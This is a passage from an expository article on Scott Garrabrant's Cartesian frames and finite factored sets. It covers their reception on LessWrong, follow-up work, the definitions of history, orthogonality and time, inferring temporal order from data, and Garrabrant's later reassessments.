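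*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* did make the list of winners. LessWrong's code includes a file, *reviewWinnerCategories.ts*, that sorts winning posts by subject, and it places the post under AI, along with the opening post on infra-Bayesianism. Pace's advocacy may have helped, since the file also includes some of his other picks, such as *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* and *Can crimes be discussed literally?*. Or the final list of winners may have extended past his cutoff of 43.

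Unlike karma, a vote like this can show that some readers still thought a post important a year later, but not that the theory is useful. The result also depends on who votes. Across all voters, the clear favorite of 2020 was a calculator for the risk of catching Covid. Among users with at least 1,000 karma, and among members of the Alignment Forum, it was a report forecasting when transformative AI would arrive.

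The signs of recognition are also not fully independent, because Pace both curated the post and wrote its only review. He worked for Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, so his list of picks received an honorable mention instead of a cash prize in the discussion thread of the *2020 Review*.

### Work that built on frames

Besides correcting the fourth post, Kumar formalized Cartesian frames in higher-order logic, a language precise enough for a computer to check the proofs. This exposed a problem of size. The agent and environment in a frame can be sets of any size, so the frames over a given W are too numerous to form a set. Higher-order logic requires every variable to have a type, so a definition that refers to "all frames" must first specify the type of their options. This technical problem disappears for finite frames, whose options one can always label with whole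 numbers, so it affects none of Garrabrant's small examples.

In 2021 Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, recast frames as "generalised models", his own format for describing how an agent's picture of the world changes. A generalised model has a set of features, a set of environments described by those features, and a probability distribution over the environments. The translation makes it possible to add probabilities, the main thing frames lack, but it doesn't determine what those probabilities should be or when an agent "almost" observes something.

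The most substantial follow-up was the 2021 paper *Cartesian Frames*, which Garrabrant wrote with the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild. It presents the theory to decision theorists and formal epistemologists as tools for manipulating sets of acts. Decision theorists usually take the available acts as given and ask which is best. If a driver discovers a country road, for example, they would ask which road she should take, while the paper examines how her old set of options relates to her new one.

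Frames suit this audience because each row is already an act in the sense of Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory is the standard account of choice under uncertainty. Savage treats an act as a function that assigns an outcome to each state of the world, and he assumes that every such function is available, even absurd ones such as an act that leads to a pleasant picnic whether or not there is a hurricane. A frame can contain any collection of rows, so it doesn't need this assumption. The drawback is that Savage used these acts to derive probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences, and the theory of frames does not yet include a substitute.

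The paper got little response on LessWrong. Garrabrant announced it there alongside a paper on his next project, and more than a year later the post had 25 points and no comments.

Little other work appears to build on frames rather than just cite them. Andrew Critch's later writing on the boundaries of agents addresses a related question with different tools. Perhaps more tellingly, when Wyeth and Hutter tried to repair AIXI in 2025, they still started from the cybernetic agent model that Garrabrant had hoped to replace. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, another attempt from that year, did the same.

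## Why finite factored sets took over, and Garrabrant's later assessments

Garrabrant had already developed a successor to Cartesian frames when the paper *Cartesian Frames* came out in September 2021. He presented it that May, six months after the last of the twelve posts, in a talk titled *Finite Factored Sets* (2021), and then set out the full theory in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021). In his AXRP interview, he said it bothered him that frames treat the function from A × E to W as basic. He had set out to derive things that other models assume, and he came to think that this function was itself derived.

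Part of this is easy to repair. A function is a relation that pairs each member of one set with exactly one member of another, so one can start from the relation and add that condition. The product A × E was harder to repair. Using it means assuming that the agent's option can change while the environment's option stays fixed, and vice versa. The theory of frames relied on this form of independence everywhere without explaining it. The assumption is also doubtful for embedded agents. If the environment contains an accurate simulation of the agent, changing the agent's choice changes the simulation too, so some pairs of options cannot occur.

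Garrabrant wanted to treat products like functions, as simpler objects that meet extra conditions. Looking for those conditions led him to the idea of orthogonality, which finite factored sets are based on.

### Factors, histories and time

In the new theory, a variable is a partition of a set S, which can be read as a question that sorts the elements of S by their answers. A *factorization* of S is a collection of these questions, called factors, such that every combination of answers picks out exactly one element. For example, the set {0, 1, 2, 3} factors into "Is it less than 2?" and "Is it even?". A *finite factored set* is a finite set together with one of its factorizations.

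The *history* of a variable X, written h(X), is the smallest set of factors whose answers settle X. Two more definitions follow from it.

- X and Y are *orthogonal* if h(X) and h(Y) have no factor in common.
- X is *before* Y if h(X) lies within h(Y), and strictly before Y if h(Y) also contains at least one further factor.

Garrabrant compares a history to the past light cone of an event in physics, the region from which a signal could have reached it. The light cone of an earlier event lies inside that of a later one. He also proved that X is before Y exactly when every variable orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X. Time can therefore be defined from orthogonality alone, which is the independence he had found unexplained in A × E.

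Conditional orthogonality is harder to define because learning a fact can connect factors that were separate. Two coin flips are orthogonal, but given that they match, each reveals the other, so the conditional history of each contains both. The history of X given an event is the smallest set of factors that determines X within the event, such that the event doesn't link any of them to the remaining factors. X and Y are orthogonal given Z if, for every answer to Z, their histories given that answer share no factors.

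The main theorem connects this to probability. Suppose one assigns probabilities to each factor's answers and treats the factors as independent. Then X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if, under every such assignment, they are conditionally independent given Z, meaning that Y carries no further information about X once Z is known.

### The umbrella as a factored set

The umbrella agent that looks out of the window has four policies and faces two kinds of weather, which makes eight pairs. These pairs form a set S, whose two factors are policy and weather. The four possible worlds now form a partition of S instead of being basic, and each world contains two pairs. For instance, "umbrella, rain" contains the pair in which the agent always carries the umbrella and the pair in which it carries the umbrella only if it rains.

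| Variable | History |
|---|---|
| Is it raining? | weather |
| Which policy does the agent follow? | policy |
| Does the agent have an umbrella? | policy, weather |
| Which of the four worlds is it? | policy, weather |

The history of the weather is a strict subset of the history of the umbrella, so the weather comes first. The blind agent can only take the umbrella or leave it, so in its case the umbrella's history contains only the policy. The umbrella and the weather are then orthogonal, and neither comes before the other.

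The definition also avoids a problem with the earlier theorem about time, which held equally well with Yosef and Zoe's three digits in reverse order. Suppose each digit may depend on all the digits before it. One yes-or-no factor settles the first digit. The second digit needs two more factors, one for each value of the first digit, and the third needs another four. The three histories therefore contain one, three and seven factors. Each history is contained in the next, which puts the digits in the right order and rules out the reverse. Garrabrant wrote in 2021 that factored sets captured a meaningful notion of time and that Cartesian frames had mostly failed to do so.

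The modeler still has to choose the factorization, and Garrabrant counts 1,681 for a set of eight elements. One can also factor the eight umbrella pairs by asking whether it is raining, whether the agent has an umbrella, and whether its policy depends on the weather. This factorization is valid because each combination of answers picks out exactly one pair, but it makes the umbrella and the weather orthogonal, which removes the order between them. With frames, the modeler had to supply a sequence of partitions instead. Supplying factors is an improvement mainly because a factorization has consequences for probabilities, so data can count for or against it.

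### Inferring time from data

Suppose someone has recorded two binary variables, X and Y, with these frequencies.

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| X = 1 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

X and Y are correlated. In 18 percent of cases both equal 1, and if they were independent the figure would be about 5 percent. Pearl's method cannot determine from two correlated variables alone whether X influences Y, Y influences X, or something else influences both.

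Garrabrant considers every variable that one can define on the same data, including Z = X xor Y, which is 1 when X and Y differ. Here Z is 1 with probability 0.1 whether X is 0 or 1, so X and Z are independent. If this independence reflects the underlying structure, so that X and Z are orthogonal, an argument from *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* gives the order.

1. Y and Z together determine X, so every factor in h(X) is in h(Y) or h(Z).
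2. h(X) and h(Z) have no factor in common, so h(X) lies within h(Y).
3. Y and X together determine Z, so by the same reasoning h(Z) also lies within h(Y).
4. Z varies, so h(Z) contains at least one factor. That factor is in h(Y) but not in h(X).

X is therefore strictly before Y in every factored set that fits the assumption, including those with hidden factors. This order matches how the numbers arose, since Y is a copy of X that gets flipped one time in ten.

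The weak point is the assumption that the independence is not a coincidence. Orthogonal variables are independent under every assignment of probabilities, but the data come from only one assignment. The same table would appear if Y came first, with a 26 percent chance of being 1, and X then differed from Y about 3 percent of the time when Y was 0 and 31 percent of the time when Y was 1. In that case, X and Z would be independent only by coincidence, and a small change to any one of the three probabilities would make them dependent. Pearl's method also has to assume that independences are not coincidences like this.

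The coincidence is unavoidable with fair coins. Rohin Shah pointed out in his summary of the theory that if X and Z are both fair, then all three pairs of variables are independent, and one cannot tell from the data which variable was computed from the other two. This matters for Garrabrant's purposes because he hoped to apply the theory to logical uncertainty, where a reasoner will often give even odds to a mathematical statement that it cannot settle. He listed the case as a major obstacle. On AXRP he suggested adding symmetries between factors to deal with such cases, and he thought this was the extension he was most likely to work on himself.

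The two-variable inference was not entirely new. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier method of causal discovery that also uses independence between functions of variables. The earlier method handles only two binary variables, while the 2024 framework covers any number of discrete variables.

### Is it really time?

In the comments on *Finite Factored Sets*, cousin_it doubted that the "before" relation had much to do with causes. In cousin_it's example, Alice knows the contents of three envelopes, and Bob knows the contents of ten, including Alice's three. Alice's knowledge is then strictly before Bob's, whether Alice looked first and told Bob or Bob looked first and told Alice. If Alice also knows the contents of an envelope Bob has never seen, her knowledge is not before Bob's, but it becomes so if she forgets what was in it.

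Garrabrant partly agreed, and said this was one reason he called the relation time rather than causality. He also accepted the odd result about forgetting. In his view, a variable is nothing more than its information content, so what Alice knows after she forgets is a different variable and can have a different place in the order. On AXRP he called this position "variable non-realism" and thought it might be his deepest difference from Pearl. It makes the theory consistent, but it also means that "before" can differ from the order in which things physically happen.

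### What carried over from frames and what did not

Finite factored sets had not yet replaced Cartesian frames in practice in May 2021, when *Finite Factored Sets* listed "Cartesian Frames Successor" among the future applications. The two theories are closely related, though. A factored set with two factors, together with a map from its elements to possible worlds, is a Cartesian frame except that it does not specify which factor is the agent and which is the environment.

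Finite factored sets kept the updateless version of observation, which treats an observer as a team. On Garrabrant's new definition, an agent observes a variable if the agent's choice is orthogonal to the variable and splits into parts, one for each value of the variable, such that each part makes no difference to the world when the variable takes a different value. The umbrella agent fails this test if its four policies form a single factor, because the plan for rain and the plan for sun then have the same history. It passes if two factors, "umbrella if it rains?" and "umbrella if it is sunny?", replace that one. Shah builds his example of rain and a wet sidewalk in the same way, with one factor for whether it rained, one for whether the sidewalk gets wet if it rains, and one for whether it gets wet if it doesn't.

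The definition of a subagent changed more. Under the old definition, C was a subagent of D if C's whole effect on the world passed through D's choices. Garrabrant told AXRP that the natural translation into finite factored sets is that D *screens off* C from the world, meaning that C and the world are orthogonal given D. He gave the example of a team whose members talk on an internal platform and act on the world only through official channels. Given what the team put out, what a single member said provides no more information about the world.

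Unlike the old relation, the new one is symmetric, because if D screens off C from the world, it also screens off the world from C. In the example of Alice and Bob's button, suppose D is their joint choice and the world records only whether the button was pressed. Alice's choice then counts as a subagent of the team, but so does the state of the button if Alice's choice takes the role of the world. Garrabrant conceded that the translation might be "lossy". The interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested limiting which variables can count as agents, which might restore the direction. Garrabrant saw no good reason to do so, because he wanted a theory that did not require deciding which variables can count as agents.

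The translation also leaves out subagents made by commitment, because a commitment shrinks the set S and the screening definition compares variables on a fixed S. None of the definitions of history, orthogonality and time uses the idea of forcing a fact to be true, the part of the first post that Pace valued most.

Garrabrant also said he felt somewhat more confused than before about how to define an agent. He had usually defined agency as a kind of time travel, in which the future affects the past because the agent predicts it and acts on the prediction. A better account of time made that metaphor harder to use. He had "a vague hope" of repairing it, because conditioning on different facts can give different time orders, and perhaps an agent is a place where those orders disagree. He also admitted that he still pictured some problems as Pearl's diagrams, which he took as a bad sign for the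 new theory, though not a strong one while it was so young.

### Boundaries and second thoughts

Garrabrant returned to the comparison in *Boundaries vs Frames* (Garrabrant, 2022), a response to a series of posts by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. Critch was trying to define the boundaries of living things, in a sense broad enough to include social boundaries. Garrabrant distinguished two ways of separating an agent from the rest of the world. He used "boundary" for a way of sorting the world's objects, such as atoms, into those inside the agent and those outside it, and "frame" for a way of factoring the world's possible states into a state of the agent and a state of the environment.

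Every boundary gives a frame, since the objects on each side have their own possible states, but many frames correspond to no boundary. A gene, a meme or an algorithm, for example, is not a particular collection of atoms. Garrabrant expected such "informational organisms" to become more powerful relative to physical ones, so he preferred to think in terms of factored states.

In the comments, Critch proposed renaming Cartesian frames "Cartesian factorizations". Garrabrant replied that he thought the benefit would be small, and that he cared more about building up factored sets than Cartesian frames. He also wrote that finite factored sets had largely been about finding "the one true underlying factorization", but that he no longer expected things to be so simple. He thought one might need several ways of splitting the world at once, with no single set of factors underlying them all. He called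 this a major change in his thinking over the previous year.

That change of mind revives part of the original case for Cartesian frames, because their morphisms relate different agent–environment splits without a common factorization. Garrabrant did not conclude that one should go back to the frames.

His other reservation was that the factored set framework is wrong in one respect, because it cannot represent "the direction of entanglement". He did not elaborate, but the difficulty follows from the definitions. If two variables share a factor and each also depends on a factor of its own, they are entangled and neither is before the other. Conditional orthogonality does not help, because it is symmetric. It can express that a cell's membrane screens off the inside from the outside, but not whether the outside is affecting the inside through the membrane or the other way around. Critch had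 just begun to distinguish active from passive parts of a boundary in his series, and Garrabrant noted that he had written his post before that distinction became central.

### The return to embedded agency

Garrabrant had developed factored sets to return to embedded agency with better tools. The application he described most fully on AXRP was to apparent causal loops. An agent's prediction of what will happen influences its decision, and its decision influences what happens, so it can look as if the outcome causes itself. Garrabrant treats the prediction as a separate variable that is a less detailed version of the outcome. In a factored set, a less detailed version of a variable is never later than the detailed one. The prediction can therefore come before the decision, and the decision before the full outcome, without a loop. This addresses the case of two agents modeling each other,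 which he had raised in the first post on frames. But it was a proposal for how to model such cases, and Shah observed in his summary that nobody had yet applied the theory to embedded agency.

Garrabrant took a further step in *Counterfactability*, posted on 7 November 2022 according to GreaterWrong's *Finite Factored Sets* page. He asks when a statement like "if the agent had carried an umbrella" has a definite meaning, and calls an event counterfactable if it screens off its own history from whatever one cares about. Carrying an umbrella usually fails this test, because one could bring it about by changing the agent's policy or, under a conditional policy, by changing the weather, and these changes lead to different worlds. It passes if one cares only about whether the agent has an umbrella, since the other differences then don't matter. The question bears on embedded agency because an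 agent that weighs its options has to imagine choices it will not make. Garrabrant warned that the post was speculative and that he might regret some of the definitions.

Other people then took up the mathematics. Magdalena Wache's illustrated introduction, from December 2022, has 174 points on GreaterWrong, compared with 148 for Garrabrant's own talk. LessWrong's *Finite Factored Sets* page also lists a reformulation by Matthias Mayer. Wache and Mayer both worked with Garrabrant on *Factored space models*, which restates the theory in the standard language of random variables.

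Garrabrant and colleagues present the theory there as an alternative to causal graphs for systems described at several levels of detail. Suppose Y is the average of many measurements X, and Z is Y plus some random noise. The measurements reveal nothing more about Z once Y is known, and Y reveals nothing more once the measurements are known, because they determine it. No causal graph can represent both facts without also implying that Z is independent of X and Y together, which is false. A factored space can represent both, and it can also reproduce the independences of any causal graph. In a factored space built from a graph, "before" matches the graph's ancestor relation.

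This work serves one of the original aims of Cartesian frames, moving between detailed and coarse descriptions, better than the others. Its definitions concern random variables, not agents, choices or subagents. The authors single out interpreting neural networks as an interesting application but do not develop it. They also maintain that their relation deserves the name "time", but leave the philosophical argument for later.
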